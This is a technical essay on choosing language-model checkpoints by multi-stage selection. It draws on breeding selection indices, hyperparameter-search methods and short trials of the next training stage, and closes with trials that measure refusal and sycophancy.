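Keeping more candidates protects against a bad proxy. The next table gives the expected value of the chosen model for different numbers of candidates kept out of 50. The column for a correlation of zero also gives the expected value when the same number of candidates is kept at random.

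| Candidates finished | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With a good proxy, finishing five candidates works nearly as well as finishing 50, and the money is better spent elsewhere. If the proxy's correlation is −0.3, the developer has to finish 20 selected candidates to do as well as with ten random ones. The number of candidates to keep therefore depends mostly on how sure the developer is about the correlation, and much less on how high the top scores are.

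The developer can guard against a harmful proxy with a smaller loss by still finishing ten candidates, but taking five from the top of the proxy ranking and drawing the other five at random from the remaining 45. The expected result is about 1.8 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.4 at −0.3. Compared with taking the top ten, this is 0.1 lower if the proxy is useful and 0.3 higher if it is harmful. The random five also provide final scores for candidates that the proxy would have rejected, which the developer needs to tell whether the proxy is useful or harmful.

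Making the candidates also costs money. Suppose making a candidate costs 10 units, scoring it costs 1, and finishing it costs 100. Making and scoring 50 candidates and finishing ten of them then costs 1,550 units. For the same money, a developer could make and finish 14 candidates without an early round, for an expected gain of 1.7. The early round beats that only if the correlation is above about 0.13. The correlation for a capability benchmark should easily exceed that, given what Fan and colleagues found, but the correlation for refusal may not among SFT checkpoints that all score about the same.

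### Carrying early scores forward

So far each round has used only its newest score, as in *independent culling*. That is enough when the final test is free of error, but the second round's test is usually another imperfect proxy, so the old score still contains information. Young proposed selecting on a partial index in the early round and on a complete index of all the scores in the last one. Cunningham published a version of multi-stage index selection in 1975. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa explain that the weights at each round come from the ordinary index equation, applied to the scores available by then.

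Suppose a score after SFT correlates 0.5 with final behaviour, a score after DPO correlates 0.6 with it, and the two scores correlate 0.4 with each other. In standard units, the best index after DPO is 0.31 times the SFT score plus 0.48 times the DPO score, which correlates 0.66 with final behaviour. If the developer selected checkpoints on the SFT score alone, these weights stay correct for the surviving checkpoints, because selecting on a predictor doesn't change the regression line.

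After a round of selection, the survivors' index values no longer follow a normal curve, so finding the best cutoffs means integrating over several correlated variables. In 1992 this took too much computer time for more than about five rounds. Xu and Muir avoided the problem by requiring each round's index to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Simple equations then give the cutoffs for any number of rounds.

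The drawback of this *decorrelated index* is that later rounds can't use a candidate's earlier lead. In the checkpoint example, the decorrelated index after DPO is the DPO score minus 0.4 times the SFT score, which measures how much better a candidate did than its SFT score predicted. Suppose candidate A scored 2.0 after SFT and 1.0 after DPO, while B scored 0.9 both times. A is ahead on both scores and on the ordinary index (1.10 to 0.71), but B is ahead on the decorrelated index (0.54 to 0.20) and is selected.

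Something similar happens in Xu and Muir's data on Rhode Island Red hens. The breeder wants hens that start laying young, and the first round selects for this. For each day of delay before the first egg, the ordinary index on all four traits subtracts 0.59, while the decorrelated index in the second round adds 1.88.

In that example, two rounds with the decorrelated index kept 90 percent of the gain from measuring everything on every bird, while discarding 46 percent of the birds early. The index can also beat culling on one new trait at a time, which ignores the earlier scores. *Multistage selection for genetic gain by orthogonal transformation*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that their decorrelated method was from 87 percent to over 300 percent as efficient as ordinary culling.

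But the ordinary index does better than the decorrelated one. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Combined Multistage Linear Genomic Selection Indices To Predict the Net Genetic Merit*, compared them on 247 maize plants, selecting first on DNA predictions and then on DNA and field measurements together. The ordinary index achieved 97.5 percent of the estimated single-round gain, and the decorrelated index achieved 90 percent. In the second round, the ordinary index had a correlation of 0.84 with the breeding target, compared with 0.63 for the decorrelated index. Cerón-Rojas, Toledo and Crossa (2019), in *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory*, also found that the ordinary index did better when the indices constrain some traits to change by a fixed amount.

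### Forty percent, or two

*Optimising multistage dairy cattle breeding schemes including genomic selection* (Börner and Reinsch, 2012) reports the largest comparison, based on a model of a breeding programme with 100,000 cows. Breeders could select bulls in up to three rounds, using pedigree, a DNA test and the milk of 99 daughters, within a budget of about €719,000 a year. Börner and Reinsch searched about 60,000 schemes for each of 975 combinations of the DNA test's accuracy and price.

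They report that decorrelated indices gained up to 40 percent less than ordinary ones. But that figure covers only the choice of bulls to father the next generation of bulls, and it comes from taking the schemes that were best for ordinary indices and recalculating them with decorrelated ones. For the whole programme, the same recalculation gave a loss of up to 29 percent a year. With the best scheme for each kind of index, the decorrelated one lost at most 5.5 percent, and 2 percent on average.

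The bad advice seems to me a bigger problem than the lost gain would be by itself.

When the DNA test had an accuracy of at least 0.45, calculations with the ordinary index always favoured choosing the bulls that father cows in two rounds, first by pedigree and then by DNA. Calculations with the decorrelated index favoured dropping the pedigree round in 680 of the 741 cases. Better pedigree information made the decorrelated DNA round less accurate, because the pedigree score already contained more of the information from the DNA test, and the decorrelated index excludes that overlap. In one case, the accuracy of the decorrelated round fell to 0.530, compared with 0.537 for pedigree alone and 0.754 for the ordinary index.

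Fast integration methods have removed the original reason for decorrelating, and Börner and Reinsch advise against it. A developer with 50 checkpoints has even less reason to decorrelate, because they can find the best cutoffs directly by simulating a few thousand selections on a laptop.

### Halving, copying and short horizons

Machine learning researchers developed their own versions of multi-stage selection, mostly to tune hyperparameters. In *successive halving*, which Jamieson and Talwalkar applied to this problem in 2016, many runs start with a small amount of training. After each round, the worse half stops and the rest get twice as much training, until one run is left.

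Anyone using the method has to assume how early a score becomes trustworthy. *Hyperband*, published by Li, Jamieson and colleagues in 2018, hedges by trying several assumptions. If a full run takes 81 units of training, its most aggressive schedule starts 81 runs with one unit each, then repeatedly keeps the best third and triples their training. Its most cautious schedule trains five runs for all 81 units. Uninformative or misleading early scores can't affect those five runs, so they offer the same protection as the five random candidates.

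*Population-based training*, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a group of models in parallel. Every so often, the weak models copy the weights of the strong ones and make random changes to their hyperparameters. Dalibard and Jaderberg showed in 2021 that this favours short-term improvement. Lowering the learning rate, for example, usually raises a model's score at once, so the models that lower it too early take over the population, and all of them then learn slowly. To fix this, they had part of the population select for long-term performance, judged partly by how fast models improve. On the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, this beat ordinary population-based training and matched a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule.

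Wu, Ren and colleagues named the underlying problem *short-horizon bias* in 2018. They analysed it in a simple model of training in which some directions are steep and noisy and others are shallow. In an invented example, the loss starts at 1.5, of which 0.5 is jitter from large steps and 1.0 is distance still to cover. A high learning rate leaves the jitter at 0.5 and removes 2 percent of the remaining distance loss per step. A rate ten times lower lets the jitter settle to about 0.03 but removes only 0.2 percent per step. The low rate is ahead after 10 steps, with a loss of 1.06 against 1.32, but behind after 100, with 0.84 against 0.63. Choosing after 10 steps would therefore pick the worse rate for a 100-step run, even if the loss were measured exactly.

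In their experiments, tuning for results 100 steps ahead still gave learning rates orders of magnitude too low. A similar result appeared more recently with the base models that scored worse before SFT and better after it because their learning rate had never fallen.

These methods compare runs by the same measure at different times. Choosing between SFT checkpoints is harder because the next stage changes the training objective, and a curve that was smooth until then may bend.

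### Stopping reinforcement learning runs early

Recent work has tried selecting by a forecast instead of the current score. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) did this for pretraining, in sweeps over hyperparameters such as batch size. It aligned each unfinished run with a predicted loss curve to estimate the run's final loss. Picking the run with the lowest current loss worked well very early in training, but selecting by the forecast gave better results for most of training. The forecast failed badly for one run with a very large batch size, whose loss was too noisy to align.

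Reinforcement learning curves are harder to forecast. The Qwen coding models, for example, peaked and then collapsed. *LLMZero* (2026) uses a language model agent to make the forecasts while it searches for good reinforcement learning strategies. Every 15 minutes, the agent compares plots of the current run with those of the best completed run and decides whether the current run is still likely to do better. Across four tasks, it stopped 62.1 percent of runs early, which saved an estimated 40 to 60 percent of the GPU time.

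That is a large saving, but a stopped run has no final score, so a developer can't tell how many winners the agent stopped. The run by Liu and colleagues whose maths score fell in the first stage of reinforcement learning and recovered strongly in the second might well have been one of them. To estimate the error rate, a developer could finish a random sample of the runs the agent chose to stop. If none of ten beats the best completed run, up to 26 percent of the stopped runs could still be winners (at 95 percent confidence). If none of thirty does, the limit is about 10 percent.

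*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines when to stop one stage and begin the next. It uses nine runs of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. It compares rules that stop after a fixed number of steps with rules that stop once the gap between student and teacher has shrunk to a set fraction of its starting size, from 0.8 down to 0.4. The researchers found that distillation could stop early without losing much accuracy, but they compared the rules on runs that had already finished, and they warn that this doesn't validate any particular threshold for a new pair of models. They advise checking whether further distillation still improves accuracy on the task.

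Accuracy on the task can level off while other behaviour is still changing. When the Olmo team extended its reinforcement learning run after the first release, safety improved and chat performance got worse. A stopping rule based only on maths scores would not have detected either change.

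## Short trials of the next training stage

A developer can give every candidate the same short trial of the next stage, score the results, and start the full stage only from the best one, rather than starting it from many candidates and stopping the weak runs. The trial might be a thousand steps of SFT for base models, or fifty steps of reinforcement learning for SFT checkpoints.

A trial shows how a candidate responds to training, which a score taken beforehand can't. For example, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that base models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlate only weakly with the same models' HealthBench scores after instruction tuning. HealthBench tests open-ended answers about health.

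### Judging a bull by his daughters

The counterpart in breeding is progeny testing, which is slower than judging the animal itself but can be much more accurate. If a male has *n* offspring by different, unrelated mothers, the offspring's average predicts his breeding value with

accuracy = √(*nh*² ÷ (4 + (*n* − 1)*h*²))

while his own measurement has an accuracy of *h*. At a heritability of 0.25, five offspring only match his own measurement's accuracy of 0.5, but 20 raise it to 0.76 and 100 to 0.93.

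A short trial of the next training stage starts from an exact copy of the checkpoint, so even a single run reflects everything the checkpoint will pass on. Running the trial with more seeds only removes noise, so its accuracy can't exceed the correlation between behaviour after a short period of training and behaviour at the end of the full process.

### Sixty-one models and 24 benchmarks

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 open models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, then scored them on that benchmark's test questions. They trained each model for five epochs at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

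The researchers compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models using *Kendall's tau*, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without fine-tuning, tau averaged 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76 percent of model pairs. With fine-tuning, it averaged 0.76, or agreement on 88 percent, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The researchers attribute the rise to identical fine-tuning evening out differences in how much material resembling each test the models had already been trained on. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute, raised the average only to 0.61.

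These averages overstate the agreement to expect when choosing between checkpoints, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any two benchmarks on which bigger models do better will largely agree. Agreement was lower among models of similar size.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Tau without fine-tuning | Tau with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
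| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Fine-tuning improved agreement between benchmarks in every group, but among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, two benchmarks still agreed on only 64 percent of pairs. Candidates from one developer are often more alike than these models.

A trial isn't always necessary. For base models, perplexity on recent text before any fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, about as high as the agreement between the benchmarks themselves. For models that were already instruction-tuned, the average tau was 0.51, so trials may be more useful for choosing among SFT checkpoints than among very different base models.

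Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between benchmarks, but two benchmarks can agree without predicting how a model behaves after a full pipeline. *Before They Can Solve* includes a small check against full pipelines. After identical SFT, three base models ranked in the same order as in the published scores of their fully post-trained versions, which different labs had made with their own recipes. But the three models were far apart to begin with.

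### How the Olmo team tests its data

Ettinger and colleagues describe how the Olmo team used trials at two scales to choose mid-training data. In a *microanneal*, the team mixes 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, trains an existing checkpoint on the mixture, and compares the result with the same checkpoint trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For maths, the team ran 80 microanneals on 25 data sources and settled on five.

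The team then added promising datasets to the next of the five full mixtures and tested each mixture before and after a quick SFT. The test after SFT was informative because the base average rose by a full point from the first mixture to the third, while the average after SFT hardly changed.

The size of a trial can affect its result. With 5 billion tokens, CraneCode, a dataset of rewritten Python code, raised a coding score by 5.0 points, while SwallowCode, the dataset it imitates, raised it by 10.3. With 12.5 billion tokens, CraneCode raised the score by 13.5 points. The team reports no larger trial of SwallowCode, so we don't know which dataset is better at that size.

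Fine-tuning every candidate in the same way also prevents formatting quirks from deciding the ranking. When the team added chat examples with special turn markers to mid-training, the models began writing those markers in their answers. Their score on a set of school maths problems fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. A short SFT that teaches all candidates the same format should make such faults matter much less.

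### Trials on checkpoints from one run

*No Second Run* applies trials to the checkpoints of a single pretraining run. The team fine-tuned 23 of them on the same 6.3 billion tokens of maths, science, code and instruction-following examples, with two passes through the data for the 13 earlier checkpoints and one for the 10 later ones. The rank correlation between scores before and after SFT was 0.80 in the earlier group and 0.44 in the later one.

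During one stretch of pretraining, the base model's average score stayed near 61 while the average after SFT rose from 65.3 to 66.8. A developer who watched only the base scores might have stopped training too soon or changed a recipe that was still working.

However, ranking the checkpoints by number of training steps would have given nearly the same order. In both groups, the published scores after SFT have a rank correlation of about 0.96 with the number of training steps, and the latest checkpoint scored highest. The trials were useful for checking whether pretraining was still helping, but a developer who only wanted to choose a checkpoint could have taken the latest one and saved the compute. The team also ran each trial with only one seed and had not yet put any checkpoint through full post-training, so it is unknown how well the trials predict the final result.

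### Starting score and slope

A trial can also measure how fast a candidate improves. *No Second Run* calls this *learning aptitude* and estimates it by scoring a model at several points during fine-tuning and fitting a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data:

score = *b* + *k* × log₁₀(*N*/*N*₀)

*N* is the amount of fine-tuning data so far and *N*₀ is the amount at the first measurement. The intercept *b* is the fitted score at that point, and the slope *k* is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. Rearranging the equation gives the amount of data a model needs to reach a target score *s*:

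*N* = *N*₀ × 10^((*s* − *b*)/*k*)

Here are two invented candidates.

| Fine-tuning data | Candidate A (*b* = 50, *k* = 4) | Candidate B (*b* = 44, *k* = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| *N*₀ | 50 | 44 |
| 10 × *N*₀ | 54 | 51 |
| 100 × *N*₀ | 58 | 58 |
| 1,000 × *N*₀ | 62 | 65 |

A is the better choice for a developer with less than 100 times *N*₀, and B is better for one with more. Reaching a score of 64 takes about 3,200 times *N*₀ with A and about 720 times *N*₀ with B.

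Suppose the real stage will use 1,000 times *N*₀, and each measured score has a standard error of 1 point. A developer who stops the trial at 10 times *N*₀ and takes the higher scorer will pick A, the wrong candidate, 98 percent of the time. Extending the two lines to 1,000 times *N*₀ does better but still picks B only 72 percent of the time, because a small error in the slope grows with the distance. A third measurement at 100 times *N*₀ raises this to 92 percent, but the trial is then no longer small, since it uses a tenth of the full amount of data.

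The team found a real crossover on BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly. After 55 steps of SFT, the team's model scored 31.3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model of the same size, scored 40.0. The team's model improved faster, by 8.6 points per tenfold increase in steps compared with 3.3, and was ahead at every shared checkpoint from step 697 onwards. Straight lines drawn from the first scores with those slopes would cross only at about step 2,450, so they predicted the right winner but put the crossover much too late.

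These comparisons are between different base models. The team leaves comparing checkpoints from a single run to future work, and neighbouring checkpoints may well have slopes too similar to tell apart.

### Learning from runs that have already finished

Sometimes a developer has already put the same base model through the next stage. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) used 18 post-training runs on two small base models to test how well such an earlier run predicts the gains from a new one. The test used maths problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10 percent of attempts. The gain on each problem is the success rate after post-training minus the rate before it. The table gives the correlation, across problems, between each predictor and the gains in a new run.

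| Predictor | Base A | Base A, separate base samples | Base B | Base B, separate base samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in one finished run | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Success rate of a larger model | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The signals include the base model's success rate on the problem and the probability it gives to a correct solution. A finished run predicted better than any of these signals on both base models, but its lead on Base A shrank when the base samples were separate.

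The reason is that both runs' gains subtract the same estimate of the base model's success rate. Suppose the true rate on a problem is 5 percent, but by bad luck the base model solved only 2 percent of the sampled attempts. The gains in both runs then look 3 points too large. On a problem where the base model was lucky, both look too small. The two sets of gains agree partly because they contain the same error:

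covariance of measured gains = covariance of true gains + variance of the error in the base rate

Duan removed the last term by sampling the base model again and using the new estimate for one of the two runs. But the new estimate used only 64 attempts per problem, while many of the original estimates used 256, and the extra noise also lowers the correlation. The true correlation for Base A is therefore probably between 0.37 and 0.52.

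These findings are about which problems improve, but a developer choosing a checkpoint wants to know which candidate improves. The gains on the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25, so a finished run is a poor guide to a different base model. A finished run could still help a developer design a trial. The test items that changed most in the last run are the most likely to change in the next one, so a trial that includes them, along with some new items, should separate the candidates faster.

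A developer with many finished runs can train a predictor on them. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and settings. The predictor uses 14 measurements of the dataset and 10 from a 100-step trial, such as how quickly the loss falls. On 370 unseen runs, its typical error was 1.47 points on MMLU, which is accurate enough to rule out failures but not to separate two candidates whose scores differ by one point. Every run started from the same model, so the predictor can compare datasets and settings but would need new data to compare checkpoints.

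### Costs and late changes

Trials take little compute compared with pretraining. The 23 trials in *No Second Run* used about 230 billion tokens in total, or 2 percent of the 11.8 trillion in the pretraining run, though scoring the results takes additional compute. Trials have less of an advantage before reinforcement learning, because the full stage is shorter and developers could instead finish it for more candidates.

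Suppose a developer has 20 candidates whose existing scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their final value, and a trial costs a twentieth of a full run. Trying all 20 costs as much as one full run. If the trial results have a correlation of 0.8 with the final value, picking the best one gains 1.5 standard deviations. For the same money, the developer could skip the trials, finish the two candidates with the best existing scores and keep the better one, for a gain of 1.3. The trials are the better use of the money only if their correlation is above about 0.71. (Screening by entropy or pass@k first would reduce the number of trials.)

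Zhang and colleagues argue that needing fewer benchmarks, once rankings agree across them, offsets some of the work of running trials. But their results for models of similar size suggest that this will save little work when comparing checkpoints.

A short trial can weaken the correlation. Luo and colleagues note that progress in fine-tuning can be uneven and emerge late, so extrapolating from the first steps can fail. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero for the first 120 steps of SFT and reached 8.8 by step 1,922. A 120-step trial would have given it a slope of zero and could not have ranked two such models.

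An early fall in the score is even harder to interpret, because a developer can't tell from the fall alone whether the score will recover. In one run of the Qwen coding experiments, the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint lost about half its pass@1 within 50 steps of reinforcement learning and never recovered, so a 50-step trial would have revealed the problem. But the maths score that Liu and colleagues tracked also fell in the first stage of reinforcement learning, then rose well above its starting point in the second.

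### Trials that measure alignment

Nearly all of these trials measured ability. The SFT data in *No Second Run* has no safety category. The Olmo team ran short SFT trials that added up to 100,000 safety examples to a base set of 100,000 others, but Ettinger and colleagues report results only for nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code, chat and instruction following. The average score rose from 39.2 to 40.9, so the safety data did not harm ability, but these tests don't measure whether it made the model safer.

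Other experiments suggest that short trials could work well for some alignment traits. Bhatia and colleagues found that a model's stance on immigration was mostly set within the first tenth of SFT, so a short SFT trial should detect it. For sycophancy, the SFT checkpoint was far better than the base model at predicting which questions the released model would give in on, although that checkpoint had been through the whole SFT stage.

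A short trial has to use the training stage that changes the trait. The models pretrained with and without toxic data differed by only about two points after SFT, but by more than ten after DPO. The web and safety branches that Lu and colleagues compared refused harmful requests almost equally often after SFT, and their refusal rates diverged only under DPO or reinforcement learning. In both cases, an SFT trial would not have shown most of the difference, but a short run of DPO on the real preference pairs might have.

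How short that run could be depends on whether candidates that keep more of their refusal early in DPO also keep more by the end, which is unknown. A developer can test this with little extra work during full runs by saving a checkpoint where a trial would have stopped, scoring it for refusal and sycophancy, and comparing the scores with those of the finished model. The saved checkpoint represents a trial fairly only if the trial uses the same learning-rate schedule as the full run, instead of lowering the rate to zero by the end of the trial.
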